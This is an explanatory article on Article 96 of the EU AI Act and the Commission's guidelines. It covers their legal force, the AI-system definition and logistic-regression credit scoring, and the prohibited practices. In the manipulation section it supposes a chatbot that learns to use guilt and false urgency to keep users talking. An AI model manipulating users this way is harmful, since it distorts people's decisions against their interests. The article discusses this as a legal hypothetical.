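# Article 96 of the EU AI Act and the Commission's guidelines

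## What Article 96 requires and what force the guidelines have

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages, the last starting on 2 August 2028. *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, explains that the Act sorts AI systems by risk. The Act prohibits some practices and puts its heaviest duties on high-risk AI systems, which Article 6 classifies by the product they belong to or the use their provider intends. Chatbots, image generators and some other systems are subject to transparency duties, and the Act leaves most other systems alone. Separate rules cover general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots.

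The Act places most duties on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. National market surveillance authorities enforce most of the rules on AI systems. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, helps implement the Act and enforces some of it. The AI Board is an advisory body made up of member state representatives.

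Article 96 requires the Commission to write guidelines that interpret the Act but are not legally binding. The guidelines are needed because the Act's wording is often very general and companies had to obey the first parts of it six months after it entered into force.

### What the Commission has to write

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 96*, a page on a Commission website, gives the wording in force since 27 July 2026. The Commission must develop guidelines on the practical implementation of the Act, "and in particular on" seven subjects:

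- (a) the requirements for high-risk systems in Articles 8 to 15 (risk management, data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and so on), together with Article 25, on who in the supply chain carries the provider's duties, and Article 26, on the duties of deployers;
- (b) the practices that Article 5 prohibits;
- (c) substantial modification, meaning an unplanned change to a marketed system that affects its compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its assessed purpose;
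- (d) the transparency duties in Article 50;
- (e) the relationship between the Act and other EU law, above all the product legislation listed in Annex I, such as the rules on medical devices;
- (f) the definition of an AI system in Article 3(1);
- (g) three provisions that let manufacturers build their AI Act compliance into the procedures they already run under product law.

The words "in particular" make this a list of examples. The Commission has a general duty to explain the Act, and it may do so on subjects outside the seven points. It did this in July 2025, when it approved guidelines on general-purpose AI models, which are not on the list. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) cite Article 96(1) as their basis but no point within it, whereas the guidelines on the definition, the prohibitions and transparency rest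 on points (f), (b) and (d) respectively.

Article 96 sets a deadline only for point (g). It leaves the timing of the other six points to the Commission, though some other articles set their own dates.

The Commission must also take account of the state of the art in AI and of harmonised standards, which are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. This is difficult for the high-risk requirements because most of the standards do not exist yet. According to the European Parliament, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one, on quality management.

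Article 96(2) requires the Commission to update earlier guidelines "when deemed necessary", either on its own initiative or at the request of the member states or the AI Office. There is no fixed review cycle. Since the AI Office is part of the Commission, the member states are the only outsiders who can formally request a revision; companies and civil society groups have no such right. In *The Commission publishes guidelines on AI system definition*, the Commission promised updates in light of practical experience and new use cases.

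### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The present wording comes from the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amended the AI Act shortly before most of the Act began to apply. Published accounts give different dates for the Omnibus's adoption. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Omnibus itself, shows that Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, the Council took its decision on 29 June, the two presidents signed the law on 8 July, and it was published on 24 July. It entered into force on 27 July.

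Its best-known effect was to postpone the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for systems tied to Annex I products. The lack of guidance contributed to that delay, even though guidance is not binding. In recital 40, EU lawmakers blamed the late arrival of standards, common specifications "and alternative guidance", along with the slow appointment of national authorities.

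The changes to Article 96 itself are shorter, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 96* compares the old and new wording. Point (a) used to stop at Article 25, so it required the Commission to issue guidance for the companies that build high-risk systems but not explicitly for the hospitals, banks and employers that use them. The new wording adds Article 26, which extends the guidance to those users.

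Point (g) is new. It requires the Commission to publish guidelines on Articles 8(2), 9(10) and 17(3) by 1 August 2027, a year before the high-risk rules apply to Annex I products. These provisions allow a maker of medical devices, for instance, to add AI-specific risks to the risk management and quality management systems it already runs under the medical device rules, instead of setting up a second set. The guidelines are to explain how to do this, so that companies avoid duplicate work. They cover only the laws in Section A of Annex I, which no longer includes machinery because the Omnibus moved it to Section B, where products are regulated mainly by sectoral law.

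The Commission must now also "involve the Board" when it issues guidelines. This was already its practice, since it consulted the Board on the definition guidelines and showed it the general-purpose model guidelines on 30 June 2025. The duty is weaker than the one for guidance on monitoring plans under Article 72(3), where the Commission must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion. The Commission must now also pay particular attention to small mid-cap companies, which are firms that have just outgrown the EU definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise. Article 96 already required this attention for small and medium-sized enterprises, local public authorities and the sectors that the Act affects most.

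### From consultation to formal adoption

Article 96 prescribes no procedure apart from the Board's involvement, but the Commission has developed a regular one. It consults the public, drafts the guidelines, approves their content in English, and formally adopts them once all the translations are ready.

The Commission separates approval from adoption to save time, because the prohibitions applied from 2 February 2025 and translation into all the official languages takes months. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2025), which approved the prohibition guidelines on 4 February, gives this explanation and adds that the guidelines would be "applicable" only from formal adoption. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) uses the same wording for the transparency guidelines.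 Since the guidelines bind nobody, "applicable" most likely means that the Commission does not hold itself to the text before adoption, although companies read the English version from the first day.

The first consultation under Article 96 covered both the definition of an AI system and the prohibited practices. The European Commission announced it in November 2024 and closed it on 11 December. It invited businesses, authorities, academics and civil society to take part, and asked mainly for practical examples. The Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, analysed the answers to the consultation's 88 questions under contract to the Commission. CEPS's *Analysis of EU AI Office stakeholder consultations* (2025) reports 72 respondents from Germany, or 18.8% of the total, which implies about 383 respondents. About 84% of respondents had their headquarters or residence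 in the EU. Belgium, where many European trade associations have their offices, came second with 58 respondents, and five member states had none.

Industry organisations, AI providers and deployers made up 47.2% of respondents, and individual citizens 5.74%, or roughly 22 people. CEPS concluded that the consultation might not fully represent those whom AI systems affect most. That is fair, but the problem is smaller than the citizen figure alone would suggest, because civil society organisations made up another 14.1%, nearly as many as AI providers at 15.1%, and academics 10.7%. The consultation also asked for examples and legal arguments, and a good argument counts even if only one respondent makes it.

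The design of the questions is a more serious problem. ARTICLE 19, a free-expression organisation, published a joint statement by two civil society coalitions that complained of little advance notice, a short deadline, strict character limits and a lack of accessible formats. The Commission had also not published a draft, so respondents could not comment on its wording. The coalitions' best example is the second question on the definition, which asked only for systems that the guidelines should exclude. Organisations that wanted a broad definition had no matching question where they could argue for one. The table of contents in the CEPS report supports this, since its heading for that question is about simple software outside the definition. The public also saw the analysis late, in May 2025 according to MLex's *Stakeholder inputs on AI Act's bans, AI definition released by EU Commission*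 (2025), three months after the Commission had published both sets of guidelines.

In later consultations, the European Commission gave respondents more draft material to comment on. In the consultation on general-purpose models, from 22 April to 22 May 2025, it proposed a specific threshold for computing power, which it later changed. For transparency, it published a full text, *Draft of the guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations* (2026), and took comments on it before approving the final content ten weeks later.

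The table below lists the dates. Two sources together establish the formal adoption of the prohibition guidelines. *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives 29 July 2025 as the date when all language versions became available. A footnote to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) gives the document number.

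| Guidelines | Legal basis | Consultation or draft | Approval of content | Formal adoption | Duty applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | Article 96(1)(b) | Consultation to 11 December 2024, no draft | 4 February 2025, C(2025) 884 | 29 July 2025, C(2025) 5052 | 2 February 2025; two added prohibitions, 2 December 2026 |
| Definition of an AI system | Article 96(1)(f) | Same consultation | 6 February 2025, C(2025) 924 | 29 July 2025, C(2025) 5053 | 2 February 2025 |
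| General-purpose AI models | Article 96(1), no point named | Consultation 22 April to 22 May 2025 | 18 July 2025, C(2025) 5045 | All 24 language versions published | 2 August 2025 |
| Transparency | Article 96(1)(d) | Draft 8 May 2026 | 20 July 2026, C(2026) 5054 | To follow translation | 2 August 2026; marking by generative systems already on the market, 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk classification | Article 6(5), in line with Article 96 | Draft only | None | None | 2 December 2027 (Annex III); 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |

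The Commission has approved each set of guidelines close to the date when the relevant rules began to apply. It approved the first two days after that date, the second four days after, and the next two about two weeks before. Anyone who waited for a version in their own language had to comply with the prohibitions for almost six months without one.

### Who has to follow the guidelines

The approved guidelines all carry much the same disclaimer. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), for example, states that the guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. An authority can fine a company for breaking the Act, but not for departing from the guidelines. Following the guidelines also creates no legal presumption of compliance, whereas a high-risk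 system that meets a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the requirements that standard covers.

The guidelines still have legal effects, and the Court's older case law gives a fair idea of what they are. None of the leading judgments concerns the AI Act, so they apply here only by analogy.

National courts probably have to consider the guidelines. In *Grimaldi* (1989), a worker in Belgium relied on Commission recommendations about occupational illness to seek compensation for a hand disease. The Court of Justice held that recommendations create no rights that a person can enforce, but that national courts must take them into consideration, especially where they supplement binding EU rules. The AI Act guidelines are "communications" and not recommendations in the Treaty's sense, so a court could try to distinguish the case. That argument would be weak, because the legislature ordered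 these guidelines to supplement a binding regulation. A judge who considers the guidelines may still reject them, and may ask the Court of Justice for a ruling instead.

The Commission is in a different position because it wrote the guidelines. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), a cartel case about the Commission's guidelines on fines, the Court found that the Commission limits its own discretion by publishing such rules. It cannot depart from them in an individual case without giving reasons that respect equal treatment. A company that relied on the AI Act guidelines could use this ruling to challenge a Commission fine. The guidelines on general-purpose models would support this argument best, because in them the Commission calls its reading the one "on which it will base its enforcement action".

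However, guidelines on what "AI system" means have a more limited effect than fining guidelines. Fining guidelines govern a decision that the law leaves to the Commission, but the Commission has no discretion over the meaning of a legal term. If the Court later interprets the term more broadly than the Commission did, a company that relied on the guidelines may escape a penalty for its past conduct, but it will have to comply from then on.

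National authorities have more freedom to depart from Commission guidance. In *Expedia* (2012), the French competition authority had acted against a joint venture between Expedia and the French railways, and Expedia pointed to a Commission notice under which agreements between companies with small market shares fall outside the competition rules. The Court held that the notice did not bind national authorities, which could take its thresholds into account but did not have to. By the same reasoning, a market surveillance authority in one country may adopt a stricter interpretation of the AI Act than the one in the guidelines, while an authority in another country follows them.

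The Act partly qualifies this. Article 99(1) requires member states to take the Article 96 guidelines into account when they set penalties and make sure those penalties work. No such instruction supported the competition notice in *Expedia*. But Article 99(1) covers only penalties, not whether anyone broke the Act, and none of the points in Article 96(1) is about penalties. Article 70(8) is looser still, since national authorities advising companies take the Commission's guidance into account only "as appropriate".

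Who enforces the Act matters most in practice, and the Digital Omnibus gave the Commission more of that power. The Commission already had exclusive power over general-purpose AI models. Under the amended Article 75, its AI Office is also the only enforcer for AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group, and for systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. Exceptions to the rule on same-company systems include Annex I products, critical infrastructure, and certain systems in policing, finance and the courts. For the systems it oversees, the AI Office can demand information, inspect premises, order access to a system, make a company's commitments binding and impose fines. It can add periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or worldwide turnover for each day of delay. The Court of Justice can review those fines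 in full and cancel, reduce or increase them.

The same guidelines can therefore give providers of similar chatbots different protection. If a large developer runs its chatbot on its own model, the AI Office supervises it and must justify any departure from the guidelines. If a small firm builds a similar chatbot on a model it licenses from someone else, a national authority normally supervises it. That authority may disagree with the Commission's interpretation and needs to persuade only its own courts, unless one of them refers the question to the Court of Justice of the EU.

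## The guidelines on what counts as an AI system

The AI Act's rules on AI systems apply only to software that meets the definition in Article 3(1). The prohibitions, the high-risk requirements and the transparency duties do not apply to other software, whatever a company uses it for. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) therefore place this test before the question of whether a system's use is high-risk.

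Since the Act does not regulate most AI systems, the definition matters most in the areas it does regulate, such as lending, hiring and public benefits. The Digital Omnibus did not change the definition. "AI system" is point (1) in the Act's list of definitions, and the amendments to that list start at point (14), according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*.

### The seven elements

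In the guidelines, the European Commission divides the definition into seven elements:

1. A machine-based system. This covers anything that computes, including quantum computers and even biological systems with computing capacity.
2. Autonomy. The system must work with some independence from people. It is enough that a person enters data and the system produces an output that nobody has exactly specified.
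3. Adaptiveness after deployment, meaning that the system goes on learning while people use it.
4. Explicit or implicit objectives. A developer may write a goal into the code, such as minimising an error, or the goal may emerge from the training data.
5. Inference. The system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs".
6. Outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions.
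7. Influence on physical or virtual environments, from a robot arm to a flow of data.

Of the seven elements in the definition, only adaptiveness is optional, because Article 3(1) says that a system "may" exhibit it. A system that stops learning when it is released can still be an AI system. The other six elements are necessary, but they need not be present throughout the system's life. For example, one may be present while developers build the system and absent once it is in use.

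Five of the six necessary elements exclude very little. A payroll program, for example, runs on a machine, calculates each salary without further help, has an objective, and produces results that determine what people are paid. Poretschkin and Naeven (2026), in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, argue that autonomy in the Act's sense comes close to plain automation, which ordinary software also has. It is therefore mainly inference that separates AI from other software, and the Commission calls it "indispensable". In the 2024 consultation, the Commission asked respondents to rate from 1 to 10 how much each element needed clarifying. According to CEPS, 142 gave inference a 10, while 125 gave "machine-based system" a 1.

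Engineers usually use "inference" to mean a finished model processing new data. The Commission reads the word more broadly and includes the building phase, in which a system derives its model from data or encoded knowledge. Whether software counts as an AI system therefore depends on how developers made it as well as on what it does. Two programs that always agree on an applicant's score could be classified differently if a person wrote one formula and a computer learned the other from data.

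### Two routes to inference

Recital 12, the part of the Act's preamble that explains the definition, names two groups of techniques that enable inference. One is machine learning, in which a system learns from data how to reach an objective. The European Commission gives the example of a spam filter. People label emails as spam or not spam, and the system finds patterns that separate the two and applies them to new emails. Other systems learn without labels. Drug companies use some of these to group chemical compounds by similarity and predict new treatments, and language models learn by predicting the next word or part of a word. A robot arm can learn to grasp objects by trial and error.

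Logic- and knowledge-based systems draw conclusions from facts and rules that experts write down, and do not have to learn from data. In early expert systems for medical diagnosis, for example, developers encoded the knowledge of many doctors, and the system reasoned from a patient's symptoms to a conclusion.

Systems that take this second route are hard to tell apart from ordinary software, because recital 12 also excludes systems that run on rules "defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations", and people write an expert system's rules too. The difference is presumably that a tax calculator carries out its rules in a fixed order, while an expert system combines them to reach conclusions that nobody wrote down in advance. The Commission does not spell this out, and its examples make the distinction less clear. It counts diagnostic expert systems as AI in one passage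 and refers to "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" in another, without explaining how the two differ.

### Four kinds of software outside the definition

The European Commission describes four kinds of software that fall outside the definition. It accepts that some of them infer "in a narrow manner", but considers their capacity to analyse patterns and adjust their output too limited.

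The Commission does not count systems for improving mathematical optimisation as AI systems. These systems speed up established calculations, and even when they learn from data, the learning improves computing performance and does not change how they make decisions. For example, a weather model may use machine learning to approximate turbulence or cloud physics faster than a full simulation would, and a satellite network may predict traffic to allocate bandwidth.

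Basic data processing follows explicit instructions, with no learning, reasoning or modelling at any stage. Examples are a database search for everyone who bought a product last month, and a sales dashboard that shows totals and trends but does not recommend what to promote.

Classical heuristics are rules of thumb for finding a good enough solution. The Commission's example is a chess program that uses the minimax method to look ahead, on the assumption that each side will play its best move, and judges positions by a preset formula. The example is awkward because minimax is a search method, and a few paragraphs earlier the Commission lists "search and optimisation methods" among the logic-based AI techniques.

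Simple prediction systems perform no better than a basic statistical rule. One such system forecasts tomorrow's temperature as the average of last week's, and another predicts a shop's daily sales from past averages.

### A credit score computed by logistic regression

Banks widely use logistic regression to estimate whether a borrower will default. An algorithm goes through the records of past borrowers and chooses a weight for each piece of information, such as income or the number of late payments. For a new applicant, the model adds up the weighted values and converts the sum into a probability of default:

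$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b$$

Here the *x* values describe the applicant, and the algorithm has learned the weights *w* and the constant *b*. Lenders usually turn the result into a scorecard. Poretschkin and Naeven built two from a public dataset of 150,000 borrowers. In one, a monthly income of 10,000 or more adds 5 points, while two or more payments 30 to 59 days late subtract 29. Every 20 extra points double the odds that the borrower will not default.

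Such a scorecard has all six necessary elements. It runs on a computer and gives each applicant a score that nobody specified. Its objective is explicit, because the algorithm minimises a measure of error. It learned its weights from labelled examples, as the spam filter did. Its output is a prediction, which influences whether someone gets a loan. Its weights do not change after release, but the definition does not require adaptiveness.

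Three of the exclusions do not fit the scorecard. It is not basic data processing, because it learns during its building phase, and it is not a classical heuristic, because its weights come from data. The exclusion for simple prediction could cover it if logistic regression counted as a "basic statistical learning rule", but the Commission's examples for that exclusion all predict an average, whereas a scorecard is meant to distinguish between applicants.

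The exclusion for optimisation is harder to interpret. Paragraph 42 of the guidelines excludes systems that improve mathematical optimisation, or that speed up or approximate long-established ways of doing it, "such as linear or logistic regression methods". MLex's *Inside the financial sector's uphill battle to escape the EU's AI Act* reports that banks had lobbied to keep logistic regression out of the definition, and many readers concluded that they had succeeded. On the day the guidelines were published, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers, users see guidelines on EU's definition of AI system* that they excluded systems using logistic regression. *What is an AI system*, a commentary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, lists linear regression among the tools that the European Commission explicitly excludes.

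The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) reads the sentence differently. In *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), it argues that regression is out of scope only in the context of improving optimisation, so a model that uses regression to make decisions about people remains in scope. The passage's heading and examples support this reading, since examples such as speeding up a weather simulation have little to do with assessing borrowers.

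But the next sentence supports the opposite reading. In it, the Commission explains that "those models" can infer but do not go beyond basic data processing, and that many years of established use may be a sign of this. That description fits regression far better than it fits a new machine learning shortcut for cloud physics. The Commission also already knew about the issue. The ACM Europe Technology Policy Committee's *Comments in Response to European Commission Call for Evidence Survey* (2024), from a professional society for computing, reproduces the consultation questionnaire, in which the Commission noted that logistic regression had "triggered questions" about the definition.

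Annex III lists credit scoring as high-risk only when an *AI system* does it, so the listing does not settle whether regression counts as an AI system. The listing is some evidence of what lawmakers wanted to cover, and excluding regression would leave out much of the credit scoring that banks do. The entry would still have a purpose, since lenders also use more complex models. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) mention no modelling technique in their pages on credit scoring. One of their high-risk examples is a system that turns payment behaviour and income into a numerical score to support lending decisions, which is what an ordinary scorecard does.

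Despite paragraph 42, the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, wrote in its banking supervision newsletter in November 2025 that there was "no clarity yet" on whether logistic regression was AI under the Act. In its *Opinion of the European Central Bank of 13 March 2026* (2026), the ECB asked lawmakers to exempt credit scoring that relies "solely on linear or logistic regressions under human supervision". It argued that such models are transparent, because a small and stable set of parameters explains every result, and that banking supervisors already scrutinise them. That is a reason to consider them less risky, but risk is not part of the definition of an AI system, and a transparent model can still infer.

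Lawmakers did not take up the proposal in the Digital Omnibus. Fraud detection is still the only exception to the credit scoring entry, according to *New application dates high risk AI system rules* by Leaseurope, the leasing industry's European federation.

The scorecard is probably an AI system. Recital 12 covers systems that learn from data, and fitting weights to past borrowers' records is learning from data. Courts must follow the Act but not the guidelines, so a lender that relies on paragraph 42 to stay outside the Act takes a considerable risk once the high-risk duties apply to credit scoring from 2 December 2027.

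### Objections to the exclusions

ICCL also argues that the exclusions conflict with the Act. Under recital 12, the capacity to infer takes a system beyond basic data processing, but the Commission describes systems that can infer and are still basic data processing. ICCL also objects that it should not matter how long a technique has been in use. The Commission's best support is the recital's phrase "simpler traditional software systems", but an old technique can still learn from data.

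This objection is strong against the exclusions for optimisation and simple prediction, because the Commission concedes that such systems may use machine learning. The other two exclusions, for basic data processing and classical heuristics, mostly follow from recital 12, which excludes systems based on rules that people wrote.

Another complaint is that the line is technically arbitrary. Before the guidelines came out, the ACM Europe Technology Policy Committee warned that using a statistical method should not by itself exclude a system. A lender can combine many logistic regressions into one model, and then combine several of those models, with no obvious point at which statistics becomes machine learning. Read literally, the Commission's performance test for simple prediction would also exclude a neural network that forecasts no better than last week's average, so poor performance could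 exempt a system from the Act.

Poretschkin and Naeven offer a more orderly way to compare borderline cases. They grade systems that learn from data by how much the data determine:

| Level | What the data determine | Example | AI system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, since people write the whole rule | Hard-coded rules | No |
| 1 | The numbers in a fixed formula | Logistic regression | Unclear |
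| 2 | A choice among options that people set in advance | Regression with automatic selection of variables | Unclear |
| 3 | The structure of the model | Decision trees | Yes |
| 4 | Also the features that the model works with | Deep neural networks | Yes |

Level 1 falls outside the definition if paragraph 42 excludes regression, but inside it if fitting a formula to data is enough. The two scorecards show that this distinction may make little difference to a borrower. For the first, an algorithm divided incomes and other values into ranges and picked the variables, which puts the whole process at level 3 even though the final model is a logistic regression. For the second, people did both jobs by hand and the computer only fitted the weights, which is level 1. On a common measure of how well a model ranks borrowers by risk, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the first scored 0.8517 and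 the second 0.8502.

If level 1 is outside the Act, a lender could leave its scope by drawing the ranges and choosing the variables by hand, with almost no loss of accuracy. According to CEPS, some consultation respondents feared this kind of loophole and were concerned that developers would relabel AI as traditional software.

A larger worry among respondents was that the Act would cover ordinary software, such as tax calculators, spreadsheet macros and basic statistical models. Many asked for a list of excluded systems. CAIDP Europe, an advocacy group, instead wanted a broader definition that did not mention inference and included systems with no autonomy. The Commission could not have adopted that definition in guidelines, because only lawmakers can remove words from Article 3(1).

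The Commission described types of excluded software but declined to make the list exhaustive or automatic. It argues that AI systems vary too much for that, that recital 12 calls for flexibility as technology changes, and that each system must be assessed on its own architecture and functions. This is reasonable for new kinds of software, since a fixed list would soon be out of date and developers could design around it.

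This answer is weaker for logistic regression, an old and common method on which companies needed a yes or a no. The Irish law firm Matheson finds in *EU Commission publishes Guidelines on definition of an "AI system"* that the guidelines do not give businesses the legal certainty they had hoped for. The criticism is fair on this point. The ECB suggested that the Commission could clarify the matter in the guidelines themselves, and rewriting paragraph 42 would be enough to show how the Commission reads the Act.

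## The guidelines on prohibited practices

Article 5 bans some AI practices outright. Eight bans have applied since 2 February 2025. The Digital Omnibus added two more, which have applied since 2 December 2026. The *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain the original eight in about 135 pages, largely through examples.

Each ban has several conditions, and a practice is banned only if it meets all of them, so a small change in how a company uses a system can take that use outside the ban. The table pairs banned examples with examples outside the bans. The banned examples follow Bundesnetzagentur's summary of the guidelines.

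| Article 5(1) | Practice | Banned | Outside the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Harmful manipulation and deception | A chatbot that encourages users to harm themselves | A chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking |
| (b) | Harmful exploitation of age, disability, or social or economic situation | An AI toy that urges children to complete dangerous challenges | A lending system that lawfully considers clients' age or finances in order to protect vulnerable borrowers |
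| (c) | Social scoring | A welfare agency's system that estimates benefit fraud from irrelevant facts such as ethnic origin | An insurer's system that raises a premium in proportion to the driver's recorded speeding |
| (d) | Predicting that a person will commit a crime, solely from profiling or personality traits | A police system that predicts terrorism from facial features alone | A forecast of where crimes are likely to happen |
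| (e) | Untargeted scraping of faces for recognition databases | A tool that gathers billions of faces from social media | A database of faces for training AI models that identifies nobody |
| (f) | Inferring emotions at work or in education | A call centre's tracking of its employees' anger | A call centre's tracking of its customers' anger |
| (g) | Inferring race, political opinions, sexual orientation and similar traits from biometric data | A social media platform that guesses users' sexual orientation from photos to target advertising | An online shop's filter that lets customers preview a product on their own face |
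| (h) | Real-time biometric identification by police in public places | Face recognition cameras that scan a shopping mall for wanted people | A search for an abducted child, under national law and with prior authorisation |

AI systems that Article 5 does not prohibit may still be subject to other rules. According to the Bundesnetzagentur, most systems that are allowed only because of an exception to a ban are high-risk. Data protection and consumer law also continue to apply.

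Nine of the ten bans cover supplying a system as well as using it. The other, on real-time identification by police, covers only use, so a company may sell such a system in the EU. Supply includes free services, downloads and access over the internet from outside the EU. The Act exempts research and development before a product's release, but not tests in real-world conditions. In one of the European Commission's examples, a town that wants to test live face recognition on volunteers in the streets during carnival must follow the Act's rules for such systems unless it uses one of the Act's special testing schemes.

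The maximum fine for breaking any of the bans is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized enterprises, the limit is the lower of the two amounts (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Small mid-cap companies also get the lower limit for some other breaches of the Act, but not for breaking a ban. A small firm with a turnover of €20 million can therefore be fined at most €1.4 million, while a small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million can be fined up to €35 million.

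### Manipulation and lawful persuasion

The ban on manipulation in point (a) has four conditions:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal techniques, which work below the level of awareness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
3. The objective or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially. This means that the system appreciably impairs their ability to make an informed decision, and they decide something they would not otherwise have decided.
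4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to do so.

Point (b) is much the same, but it covers systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, rather than systems that use a manipulative technique.

Nobody has to intend the manipulation, since an "effect" is enough. A company might train a chatbot to keep people talking, and the chatbot might learn to use guilt and false urgency to do so. If this is likely to cause significant harm, the company can break the law without having planned the manipulation.

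The harm condition limits the ban most. The European Commission recognises physical, psychological and financial harm. Injuries and deaths clearly qualify, as does a sufficiently serious effect on health or the destruction of property, which Abreu Advogados (2025), a Portuguese law firm, lists among the guidelines' examples. For less obvious cases, the Commission gives factors to consider but no numerical threshold. *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, a briefing from the Irish law firm Arthur Cox, explains that these include the severity of the harm, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, how long it lasts and whether they can recover. Cumulative effects also count, so a companion chatbot could cause significant harm over months through conversations that are each fairly harmless.

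Lawful persuasion is transparent, gives people accurate information and leaves them free to choose, though it may appeal to emotions as well as reason. For example, an online shop is persuading customers when it recommends products based on their known preferences, explains how it does so and lets them change the settings. Flashing images too briefly for customers to notice is manipulation.

Even the flashing images might not break Article 5 if they only lead someone to buy an unnecessary pair of shoes, because that harm is probably not significant. DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) cites paragraph 134 of the guidelines for this threshold. Consumer law may forbid the technique anyway, but with different penalties.

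Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), a law firm's analysis, notes that readers could take the guidelines to permit subconscious manipulation that is not intended to cause harm. This worry is partly justified, because the Commission accepts a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking, even though quitting causes some discomfort and stress. But good intentions do not exempt a provider, so the ban would cover a diet chatbot meant to help users if its hidden techniques were likely to push them into an eating disorder.

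### A call centre that tracks emotions

Article 5(1)(f) bans a call centre, for example, from using software to detect anger in its employees' voices. Lawmakers were concerned about the unequal power between employers and workers, and doubted that such software works reliably, since people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. The European Commission also applies the ban to job applicants.

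A company may use emotion recognition software on its customers, for instance to help employees deal with angry callers. The ban on emotion recognition covers only workplaces and educational institutions, and a caller is neither an employee nor a student of the company. The software must not also analyse the employee's side of the call. The Commission says that shops and banks that use cameras to spot suspicious customers must likewise ensure that the system does not track staff. Tracking customers' emotions is still a high-risk use, and the company has to tell callers about it.

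The Commission reads the ban in Article 5(1)(f) as covering only systems that infer emotions from biometric data, meaning data about a person's physical or behavioural characteristics. Article 5(1)(f) does not mention biometric data, but the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system does. Voices, facial expressions and typing rhythm are biometric data, but the words someone types are not. Systems that infer emotions from other data fall outside the ban, according to Stevens & Bolton, a British law firm. Article 5 therefore does not stop an employer from running software over employees' emails to judge whether they sound irritated.

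This leaves an obvious way around the ban. The call centre could transcribe its employees' calls and analyse the transcripts for anger. The result would be less accurate than an analysis of the voice, but that would make little difference to an employee whose manager receives an anger score every evening. There is a good legal case for the Commission's reading, which keeps the ban consistent with the rest of the Act. But it leaves a practice very close to the banned one to be regulated under employment and data protection law.

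Physical states such as pain and tiredness are not emotions, so software that detects when a driver is falling asleep is outside the ban. Software infers an emotion if it classifies a smiling person as happy, but not if it only detects the smile.

Article 5(1)(f) makes an exception for medical and safety reasons, and the European Commission interprets it narrowly:

- Medical use means treatment with approved medical devices. It does not include general monitoring of stress, so the call centre may not use the software to look for burnout or depression among its employees, even if it wants to help them.
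- Safety means protecting life and health. An employer cannot rely on it to prevent theft or fraud.

In either case the system must be necessary and proportionate, and the employer's wish to run the business better does not by itself make it necessary.

### Providers, deployers and general-purpose systems

The call centre is the deployer, and it breaks the ban even if the software's provider forbade this use in the contract. The European Commission reads "use" to include any misuse that amounts to a banned practice, whether or not the provider could have foreseen it. The call centre is responsible, and employees who operate the software on its instructions are not deployers. A company that builds the software for itself is both provider and deployer.

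The Commission wants the duties of providers and deployers to reflect who is best placed to act, which matters most for general-purpose systems such as chatbots, which have no single intended use. According to the guidelines, a provider must not release a system that is reasonably likely to behave in a banned way or to serve a banned use directly. It should build in effective safeguards against foreseeable misuse, as far as these are feasible and proportionate. It should also exclude banned uses in its terms and explain to deployers what human oversight the system needs. Deployers must not bypass the safeguards.

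If a general-purpose chatbot readily encourages self-harm, a ban in the provider's terms of use is probably not enough. A provider whose chatbot can describe the mood of a voice recording is easier to defend, because that function is lawful in a shop but unlawful in an office, and the provider often cannot tell where the user is. That provider has to rely more on its terms of use and instructions to prevent unlawful use.

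### Wide exceptions and vague thresholds

The most questionable exception in the guidelines allows an employer, again a call centre, to analyse employees' emotions for training, provided that the results do not reach the human resources department or affect assessments and promotions. Wiggin's *EU AI ACT*, another law firm's summary, also covers this passage. Article 5(1)(f) makes exceptions only for medical and safety reasons, and training is neither. The conditions partly address the concern about unequal power, since an employer cannot deny someone a promotion because of an anger score. They do not address the doubts about reliability, and an employee would find it difficult to prove that a manager had seen the results. A court could well reject this exception.

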